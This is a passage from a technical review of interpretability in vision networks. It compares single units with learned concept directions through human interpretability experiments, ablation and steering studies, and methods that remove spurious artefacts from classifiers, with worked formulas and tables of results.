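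Someone still has to name the dictionary's contents, whatever its size. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden's labels, so the names were again limited to a fixed list of concepts, which searching without labels was meant to avoid. A vision-language model can suggest names from the images that activate a feature most strongly, but it may name something that merely appears alongside the feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes giving the model a blank white image, increasing the feature's activation inside its vision encoder, and asking what it sees.

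Checking that a name fits a direction is harder than suggesting the name. A convincing test would need images in which only one visual attribute changes, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that such images are hard to obtain.

Some concepts may not have a single direction. If a layer stores hue as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), no single direction can represent all the hues. A sparse autoencoder could rebuild the circle from three directions 120 degrees apart, which someone might name "red", "green" and "blue", but it could do so equally well with all three rotated by 40 degrees. Two runs could therefore produce different dictionaries without either being wrong, and it would be a mistake to treat the three names as separate concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues suspect something similar in their underwater unit, whose images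 of divers and coral may lie along a continuum.

### When the concept is already known

A probe trained on labels should have an advantage when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested this in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. They compared the directions learned by their unsupervised method with probes for the concepts that Network Dissection had assigned to those directions. This choice of concepts favored the unsupervised method because it left out concepts the method had missed.

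| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on labels | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Directions learned without labels | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Learned directions with the same name, combined | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Learned directions with thresholds set using labels | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The learned directions were almost as precise as the probes but missed four-fifths of the patches that showed the concept. Combining directions with the same name raised recall, which suggests that each had captured only some instances, such as one kind of building. Adjusting the thresholds raised recall more, because many of the missed patches lay in roughly the right direction but fell below a strict cut-off. Even after these changes, which used the labels, the directions performed much worse than the probes.

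## Which do people find easier to understand?

A direction can match a labelled concept better than any single unit does and still be hard to understand. Researchers measure how easy a unit or direction is to understand by showing people images that activate it and checking whether those people can predict how it responds to new images.

### The two-image test

Most studies use a test from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side, nine that activate it weakly. Two new images, one from each end of the unit's range, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that should activate the unit strongly. The choice is easy if, for example, all nine strongly activating images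 show wheels. Guessing would be right half of the time.

For units in GoogLeNet, participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. With no examples, they did little better than chance. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but photographs also worked better in the second. People with experience of such networks did no better than others, so later researchers could recruit participants online.

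These scores are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues chose images from the extremes of each unit's range. They also report often being surprised when participants found the right answer. A possible explanation is that people can pass the test by working out what a unit does not respond to, since three participants said the weak images were important to their decisions.

### Single units in many networks

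In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the test to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not help, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, one of the oldest.

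Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers made the test slightly harder. For two of the networks, they kept the same kind of examples but chose less extreme test images, starting with the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Units that were easy in the original test were not always easy in the harder one. People who recognise what a unit's top images have in common may therefore know little about its weaker activations. In Oikarinen and Weng's experiments, these weaker activations account for most of a unit's effect on the output.

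Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. For each test image, they subtracted its average similarity to the weak examples from its average similarity to the strong ones. If this difference is Δ₊ for the correct image and Δ₋ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

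p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a few human scores. The average of *p* over 20 trials had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the 0.82 that the noise in the human answers would allow. Across 835 networks, GoogLeNet had the highest average, and more accurate networks tended to have lower ones.

The researchers also used this score to compare units with the directions learned by sparse autoencoders in two layers. The directions scored about the same as the units in a GoogLeNet layer, where the units averaged 0.912, but reached as much as 0.922 in a ResNet-50 layer, where the units averaged only 0.854. Learned directions may therefore help most where the units are hard to understand, though two layers are too few to establish this.

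### Units against directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, first published in 2024 and revised in March 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared how easily people understand units and directions. They recruited 481 participants, who gave 16,835 responses, and analysed the results of the 392 who passed their quality checks. Each participant saw only units or only directions.

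The researchers tested 80 units in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG16, and paired each unit with a direction from CRAFT, the method based on non-negative matrix factorisation. They ran CRAFT on images that strongly activated the unit, extracted ten directions and kept the one that was active most often. They didn't choose a direction at random because some of the ten might capture only noise. They also decided against the direction with the most influence on the output, because they hadn't chosen the units that way.

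| Experiment | Network | Units | Directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| Image categories controlled | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| Image categories controlled | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The second experiment dealt with a flaw that Colin and colleagues noticed in the first. In one trial, the weak images made it obvious that the unit did not respond to monkeys, so a participant could reject the test image of a monkey without knowing what the strong images had in common. Similarly, if a unit detects fish scales, its strong images show fish and its weak ones may show dogs, so a participant could tell the two sets apart without realizing that the unit detects scales.

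To remove this shortcut, Colin and colleagues looked up the ImageNet categories of the strong images and searched the unit's 400 weakest images for nine from the same categories. If there were too few, they used broader categories, for example dogs in general instead of a single breed. They found enough images for all but one unit, which they dropped along with its direction. After looking through the trials, they thought the control had only partly worked.

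The difference nearly doubled in ResNet-50, which makes sense if people rely on the shortcut more when the strong images have no clear theme. But accuracy for directions also rose, from 83.5% to 85.1%, even though removing a shortcut should not make the test easier. Each experiment used different people, so changes of a point or two may be noise.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether the directions were important to the network's classifications, not just easy to understand. For the 300 images that activated each unit or direction most, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the class score. Importance did not differ significantly between the paired units and directions in ResNet-50, and the directions were slightly more important in VGG16. This makes the comparison fairer, but it shows only that the directions mattered about as much as randomly chosen units did. The method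 also estimates importance from gradients rather than measuring the effect of removing a unit or direction.

### Does the advantage grow with depth?

People found directions from deeper layers easier to understand. For directions, the correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions over units grows with depth.

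It is plausible that the advantage of directions over units grows with depth, because deeper layers represent more complex things, but the evidence is weak, especially in VGG16. The correlation is significant for directions and not for units, but that does not show that the two correlations differ. A rough test of the difference, which treats units and directions as independent, gives p-values of about 0.09 for ResNet-50 and 0.34 for VGG16.

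### Axis alignment and the ranking of networks

Colin and colleagues measured how close each direction was to a single unit. For a direction *d* in a layer with *p* units, the axis-alignment score is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights, which CRAFT never allows to be negative, and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the vector. The score is 1 for a single unit and 0 for a direction with equal weights on every unit. In a layer with four units, it gives these results:

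| Direction | Axis alignment |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 0.74 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The average score was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer with 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 units would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 would score 0.45. The directions in both networks were therefore far from single units, and the difference between the networks was fairly small.

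Colin and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50. But CRAFT had only ten directions to rebuild the activations of a whole layer, so it had to combine many units whether or not the network's features overlapped. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Colin and colleagues call ResNet-50's representations only "potentially more superposed".

The choice between units and directions also affected which network looked more readable. People did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16 with directions (85.1% compared with 81.5%), but about equally well on both with units (76.2% and 77.1%). The automated score from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, also based on units, was slightly better for VGG16. Ranking networks by how readable their units are may therefore be a poor guide to how readable their learned directions are.

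### How strong is the case for directions?

The largest difference, 8.9 points, is modest, although it means people made 37% fewer mistakes with directions than with units. The result also covers only a narrow set of directions. Each came from images that already activated one unit, and the selection rule favoured the most common theme among them. If a unit's top images show dogs, snow and a few odd scenes, the paired direction may capture just the dogs, which people unsurprisingly find easier to recognise than the full mixture. Nobody tested whether people could understand the other nine directions. Colin and colleagues suggest that future studies extract directions from a whole layer.

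The test can also give a perfect score to a unit that seems to have two meanings, which is the problem that directions are supposed to solve. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and its nine strong images show five cats and four cars. A participant who then sees a car and a teapot will choose the car, and the unit will get a perfect score. The test penalises units with confusing images more than units with two clear themes, so it may understate the advantage of directions that separate such themes.

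People may find a set of images coherent without understanding what the network computes. The strong images for each unit came from its top 150 out of 50,000, or 0.3%. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on the automated version of the test. Many of its units seemed to respond to colour, which people can recognise in the images even though the network has learned nothing.

None of these experiments included CAVs. Each CAV has a name, so a useful test would be whether people can guess that name from the CAV's highest-scoring images. For example, they might describe the CAV for chief executives as "pinstripes" instead. The human comparison also covered only two networks, both convolutional.

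### How much of a score is understanding?

A further experiment, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), measured how well people score without useful examples. Participants took the original test, but the strong images were replaced with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. The expected score was 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

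With the proper examples, the scores in the 2023 study were about 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues argue that the transformer is more interpretable despite its lower raw score.

Subtraction may overcorrect, because someone who understands the strong images has no need of a shortcut. Suppose people understand a share *u* of the trials and get the rest right at the baseline rate *b*:

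accuracy = u + (1 − u)b

For ResNet-50, *u* is (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.58. For the transformer, it is (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.57. By this calculation the networks score almost the same, and neither ranking is reliable.

The same calculation can test whether people understand directions better than units, although no baseline was measured for directions. If the baseline for ResNet-50's units was still 60% after the category control, people understood about 40% of the unit trials. If they understood directions no better, shortcuts would have to work 75% of the time to explain the 85.1% for directions. That seems unlikely because the control had already made shortcuts harder to use, so at least part of the advantage for directions is probably real.

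### Pointing and describing

To avoid the shortcut altogether, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated a direction, and heatmaps of where the direction was active in each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. Others described in their own words what the direction represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

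The directions came from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four were general-purpose models: CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images with text, and DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, trained on images alone. The table gives median scores for location and agreement, along with the confidence ratings. A location score of 50 means the direction's activity was only average where the participant clicked. Agreement is the similarity between people's descriptions of the same direction, as measured by a language model.

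| Network | Location | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, but it had the lowest scores for location and agreement. A set of images can therefore give people a strong impression of what a direction means even when they disagree about the meaning. Studies that only ask people how interpretable something seems could miss this disagreement.

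All four general-purpose models scored below ViT-B, the network of similar size trained on labels. A sparse autoencoder does not guarantee readable directions, but the experiment did not include single units, so it cannot show whether the autoencoders' directions are easier to understand than single units.

Networks whose directions were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for location. That makes sense because a small area gives people something specific to look at, but the correlation comes from only six networks. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among individual units in 2023 and found no reliable one.

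### How many concepts can people use?

Even if each direction is easy to read, an explanation may contain too many of them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a weighted sum of 37 concepts explains a scene classifier's answer, "bedroom". The weights range from +4.2 for "bed" to −1.5 for "coffee table".

In one study, 125 people worked with explanations of different lengths. Participants correctly recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts in each image when there were 8 concepts, and 56.8% when there were 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. Participants who had explanations with 8 concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who had example images instead. Scores varied so much from person to person that the difference is little evidence of an advantage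 for named concepts.

Short explanations can also mislead if the concept names they use are unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 units twice, each time with a different part of the Broden dataset, and 60 units got very different names. One was labelled "pool table" the first time and "horse" the second. Both names are easy to understand, but a reader who saw only one would not know that it depended on the choice of images.

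The limit of about 32 concepts is a particular problem for large dictionaries. The autoencoders for the ViT-B-sized models in the pointing and describing tasks each had 7,680 directions, with up to 38 active in a single image patch. Researchers can show people just the most important directions, as Colin and colleagues did by selecting three per image, but a short list may leave out much of what influenced the model's answer.

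## Which does the model rely on, units or directions?

A unit or direction can be understandable to people and still have no effect on a network's answers. To test whether the network relies on it, researchers need to make a larger change than the tiny one a TCAV score describes. They usually run an image through the network up to one layer, change the activations there, and let the later layers finish the computation.

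### Removing and adding

To remove a unit, researchers set its activation to zero or to its average over many images, which they call ablation. To remove a direction *v* of length 1, they subtract the part of the activations *x* that lies along it:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

If *v* is (1, 0), this just sets unit 1 to zero. A common variant gives every image the same reading along *v* as some reference point *z*, such as the average of images without the concept:

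x′ = x − (v · x)v + (v · z)v

To add a concept, researchers add a multiple of its vector, x′ = x + αv, which they call steering.

Removing a direction is not always the same as removing the concept. In the earlier layer where stripes add (1, 0) and grass adds (1, 1), the zebra on grass had activations (3, 2). Without its stripes it should have (2, 2), like the horse on grass.

| Intervention on (3, 2) | Result |
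|---|---|
| Set unit 1 to zero | (0, 2) |
| Set unit 1 to its average over the four photographs | (1.5, 2) |
| Remove the classifier's direction, (1, −1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Measure the stripes with the classifier, then subtract that amount of (1, 0) | (2, 2) |

Only the last intervention is right. It uses one direction to measure the stripes and another to remove them. Removing the classifier's direction gets rid of the stripes but adds grass. Both changes to unit 1 leave its activation lower than unit 2's, which no mixture of stripes and grass could produce.

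### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that strongly prefer one class are more important than others. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_other is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for bedrooms and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

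Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time in three networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. The correlation was −0.428 in an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units raised the loss no more than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

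Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Class selectivity also differs from concept selectivity. A perfect wheel detector would respond to cabs, fire engines and bicycles, so it would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it. The results may not hold for edge orientation, since Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite work by Ukita in which removing orientation-selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones.

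### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, one unit in the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms.

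These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. In the same layer, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. The largest loss in any class was 50 points.

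Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the effect of removing a unit, because with 365 classes some will lose accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues also ran a comparison with the same bias. They rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one rotated axis at a time and then rotated the activations back. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when the researchers removed units. Rotation preserves lengths, so the units and the rotated axes account for the same total squared activation, which makes the comparison fair on average. The result shows that these networks rely on their units more than on random directions, which are a weak baseline.

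Class selectivity predicted damage to the worst-hit class well but overall damage poorly. A unit's match with Broden's concepts was a weaker predictor of the size of the damage, but it helped to predict which class would be hit hardest. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from each unit's IoU scores. On two copies of AlexNet not used in training the classifier, it picked the right class, out of 365, for 39% of the units. This is some of the best evidence that Network Dissection's scores are related to what a network uses.

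Removing several units did more damage. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. They do not report using separate images to choose the units and measure the drop, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

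In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), David Bau and colleagues also removed small groups of units from a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, which has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. Removing the 20 units most important to a class, such as "ski resort", left the network barely able to tell that class from others, whereas removing the other 492 had a much smaller effect on it. They then studied a network that generates pictures, where the effects are visible. Removing units that matched trees made trees disappear from outdoor scenes. Switching on units that matched doors added doors, but mainly where a door made sense, such as on the wall of a building, so other parts of the network also influenced whether a door appeared.

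None of this shows that a network needs selective units to perform well. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can test only the units a trained network already has, so they penalised class selectivity during training instead. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity is important in the first epochs, or passes through the training images. A trained network may still rely on its bed unit even if it could have learned to perform well without one.

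### Splitting a class score into concepts

Also in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues proposed interpretable basis decomposition, which expresses a class score in terms of concept directions. In many networks, the last layer computes the score as w · a, where *a* is a list of activations and *w* is the class's weights. The method rewrites the weights as a sum of concept vectors, which come from linear probes, plus a remainder *r*:

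w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

Suppose the weights *w* for "bedroom" are (3, 1), the vector for "bed" is (1, 0) and the vector for "lamp" is (1, 1). Then *w* is twice the "bed" vector plus the "lamp" vector. For an image with activations (2, 1), the score is 7, of which "bed" contributes 4 and "lamp" contributes 3.

Deleting the "bed" term would lower the score by exactly 4, because the last layer only adds. But this does not show that the network relies on beds, since how the score is split depends on the list of concepts. With the vectors (1, 0) for "pillow" and (0, 1) for "window", the same score splits into 6 and 1, and both splits are exact. The method also changes only the formula for the score, not the activations, so it cannot show how later layers would respond if a concept were removed.

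### Removing artefacts from classifiers

Removing a direction has a practical use when a network relies on something it should ignore, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion. Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) uses the formula with the reference point *z*, which it sets to the average activations of images without the artefact. Afterwards, every image has the same reading along the artefact's vector, so the later layers can't use that reading to tell classes apart. A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with an extra penalty:

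λ(∇h(a) · v)²

The term in brackets is TCAV's conceptual sensitivity, so the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small steps along *v*.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested such methods by adding an artefact to some training images of one class, then measuring accuracy on images without the artefact and on images of all classes with the artefact. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 corrected with a version of P-ClArC that changes only images in which it detects the artefact.

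| Images | Artefact | Accuracy without artefact | Accuracy with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope | 87% | 60% |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 81% | 76% |

All the tested methods improved accuracy on images with the artefact, which is evidence that the networks had relied on something along these directions. But the remaining 27-point gap for the black circle suggests that the correction missed much of what the network used.

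The version in the table changes only some images because valid concepts may overlap with the artefact's vector. If the vector for a ruler is (1, 1) and a skin feature adds (1, 0), removing the ruler's vector turns the skin feature into (0.5, −0.5), which halves its first activation. Pahde and colleagues call this harm collateral damage.

They also compared CAVs with single units, but only for finding images that contain an artefact. CAVs generally ranked these images better than the best unit did.

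Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the corrections under harder conditions. For most tasks, they trained a ResNet-18 on 800 images in which a misleading feature almost always went with one class. For example, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. That left eight training images in each rare group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and misleading feature. Group DRO, which uses no concept vectors, retrains the network with more weight on the groups it gets wrong. CFKD, in the last column, adds edited images in which the misleading feature changes but the class does not.

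| Task and misleading feature | No correction | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
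| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

The follicle dataset kept its natural, less extreme imbalance. P-ClArC improved the average in all nine versions of the tasks, and RR-ClArC improved it in eight. For gender, both methods gained less than two points in the version shown. Gender involves many visible features, such as beards and make-up, and eight images are very few for estimating a direction for them.

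Delzer and Bender also retrained the later layers after the projection, and they did not test the same procedure with a random direction. Some of the improvement from P-ClArC may come from the retraining, so these gains do not measure only how much the model relies on the direction.

Choosing the layer was another problem. For blond hair, in a version with a different imbalance, P-ClArC worked best in layer 6 on the test images but in layer 1 on the validation images, which included only two from the rarest group. Errors in the labels could also undo the benefit. When the researchers used labels from an automatic clustering method, RR-ClArC's accuracy on follicles fell to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

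All of these corrections remove one concept at a time. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* instead searches CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the model's answer. For some correctly classified images of ships, the network changed its answer when the researchers erased "bay" and "countryside" together but not when they erased either alone, so testing single concepts would have missed both. The paper notes, however, that erasing one concept can also change the strength of others.

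### Adding concepts to multimodal models

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) computed concept vectors for six models that take images and produce text. For each concept, they averaged the difference in activations over 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. They added this vector to the model's activations while it described other images, and used GPT-4o to check whether the concept appeared in the description.

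They also defined a faithfulness ratio based on logits, the scores a language model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities:

ρ = (rise in the concept word's logit when the vector is added) / (rise when the image really contains the concept)

A value of 1 means that the vector raises the word's score as much as the real concept does.

| Kind of concept | Success rate in the best layer, average of six models | Faithfulness ratio, range |
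|---|---|---|
| Object, such as a cat | 59% | 0.88–0.98 |
| Visual style | 26% | 0.85–0.97 |
| Emotion | 75% | 0.85–0.94 |
| Abstract concept, such as justice | 25% | 0.78–0.88 |

The success rates show that the vectors can change what the models write, although the rates may be a little too high. If the original description already mentioned the concept, GPT-4o could count the new description as a success just for keeping it.

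Deng and colleagues conclude too much when they take the high ratios as evidence that the vectors are genuine representations of the concepts, because a ratio near 1 can follow from how they made the vector. Suppose the rest of the model were linear, so that a word's logit was u · x. Adding the average difference *v* would raise the logit by u · v. The average rise between the real images would also be u · v, because *v* is the average difference between those images. The ratio would then be exactly 1, even if every image of a cat also contained a sofa and *v* represented both. Real models are not linear, but little computation follows the last few layers, so a high ratio there is weak evidence.

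The ratio also covers only one word's score. For abstract concepts, the vectors reproduced at least 78% of the rise in the word's logit but succeeded in only a quarter of the descriptions. In another test, a vector for extra lines in geometry diagrams raised the scores of words such as "parallel" but not of words for actions such as "connect". The vector did not make the models significantly better at solving the problems.

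Subtracting an object's vector made the models mention the object much less often, especially in deeper layers. Yet the exponential of the logit for the object's word rose by a factor of a million to a hundred million. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models compensate by paying more attention to the image, but acknowledge that they inferred this rather than observed it directly. A simpler explanation may be that the logits of all words rose. Adding 15 to every logit would multiply this measure by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, without making any word more likely, so the word's probability would be a better measure.

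### What can mislead

An intervention may give the later layers activations that no image would produce. Suppose a layer never has negative activations and an image gives (3, 0). Removing the direction (1, 1) leaves (1.5, −1.5), and the next layer may respond strangely. Setting a unit to zero can't produce a negative number, so removing a direction may do more damage than removing a unit, for reasons unrelated to the concept. Large steps cause similar trouble. When Deng and colleagues multiplied their vectors by five, the success rate collapsed in the last layers.

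The effect of removing a unit depends on whether it is set to zero or to its average. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage. If a unit's activation is 0 for nine images and 5 for a tenth, its average is 0.5. Setting the unit to zero changes its activation for one image, while setting it to 0.5 changes its activation for all ten.

The opposite error is to conclude that a unit is unimportant because removing it has no effect. Suppose two units both detect wheels and the next layer uses the higher activation. If the activations are (2, 2), removing either unit still leaves the next layer with a 2, but removing the direction (1, 1) sets both to zero. The direction would seem much more important, although removing both units together would have the same effect. Leavitt and Morcos cite such redundancy as a reason to distrust single-unit ablation. In *Towards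 falsifiable interpretability research*, they describe an experiment that removed units cumulatively and found selectivity mildly beneficial, although removing them one at a time had suggested otherwise.

A vector can also change the network's answer without representing the concept. The gradient of the zebra score is the direction that raises the score fastest, whether or not it is related to stripes, and any vector that points partly the same way will raise the score too. To show that a "stripes" vector represents stripes, researchers therefore need to check both that it makes the network answer "zebra" and that it has the same effect as real stripes on other classes, such as tigers and striped shirts.

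Random directions are a useful control only if they change the activations by a similar amount. In a layer with 256 units, removing a random direction typically takes away about 6% of the length of an image's activations, while removing a concept's direction might take away half. The concept would appear important just because the change was larger. A better control moves the activations the same distance in a random direction. Researchers could get more realistic directions by taking the difference between the average activations of two random groups of images, since these differences reflect how activations vary.

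### What would a fair comparison look like?

None of the studies above removes a unit and a direction for the same concept from the same vision model and compares the effects. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but they used random directions. Colin and colleagues paired units with learned directions, but estimated importance from gradients instead of removing anything.

A fair test could use a classifier trained on images in which one class usually has a timestamp. Researchers can add the timestamp to any image or erase it, and so measure how much the class scores depend on it. They would use one set of images to choose the best unit and the best group of ten units, and to fit the direction. On a second set, they would try to make the activations of each stamped image match those of the same image without the stamp. Each intervention would need its own random control of the same size.

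Here are invented results for one image whose class usually has the stamp.

| Version of the image | Score for the stamped class | Score for another class |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with stamp | 10 | 5 |
| Stamp erased from the image | 4 | 5 |
| Best unit removed | 8 | 5 |
| Best ten units removed | 5 | 5 |
| Direction removed | 4 | 2 |
| Random change as large as removing the direction | 9 | 4 |

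Erasing the timestamp lowers the first class's score by 6 points. Removing the direction lowers it by the same amount, but also lowers the other class's score by 3, so it removes more than the timestamp. Removing the best unit leaves the other class's score unchanged but lowers the first by only 2 points. Removing the group of ten units comes closest overall to the effect of erasing the timestamp. A researcher who didn't test this group might conclude that the network relies on a direction that no small set of units could replace. The comparison would have to cover several layers and concepts, because a timestamp may be much easier to isolate than a concept such as gender.
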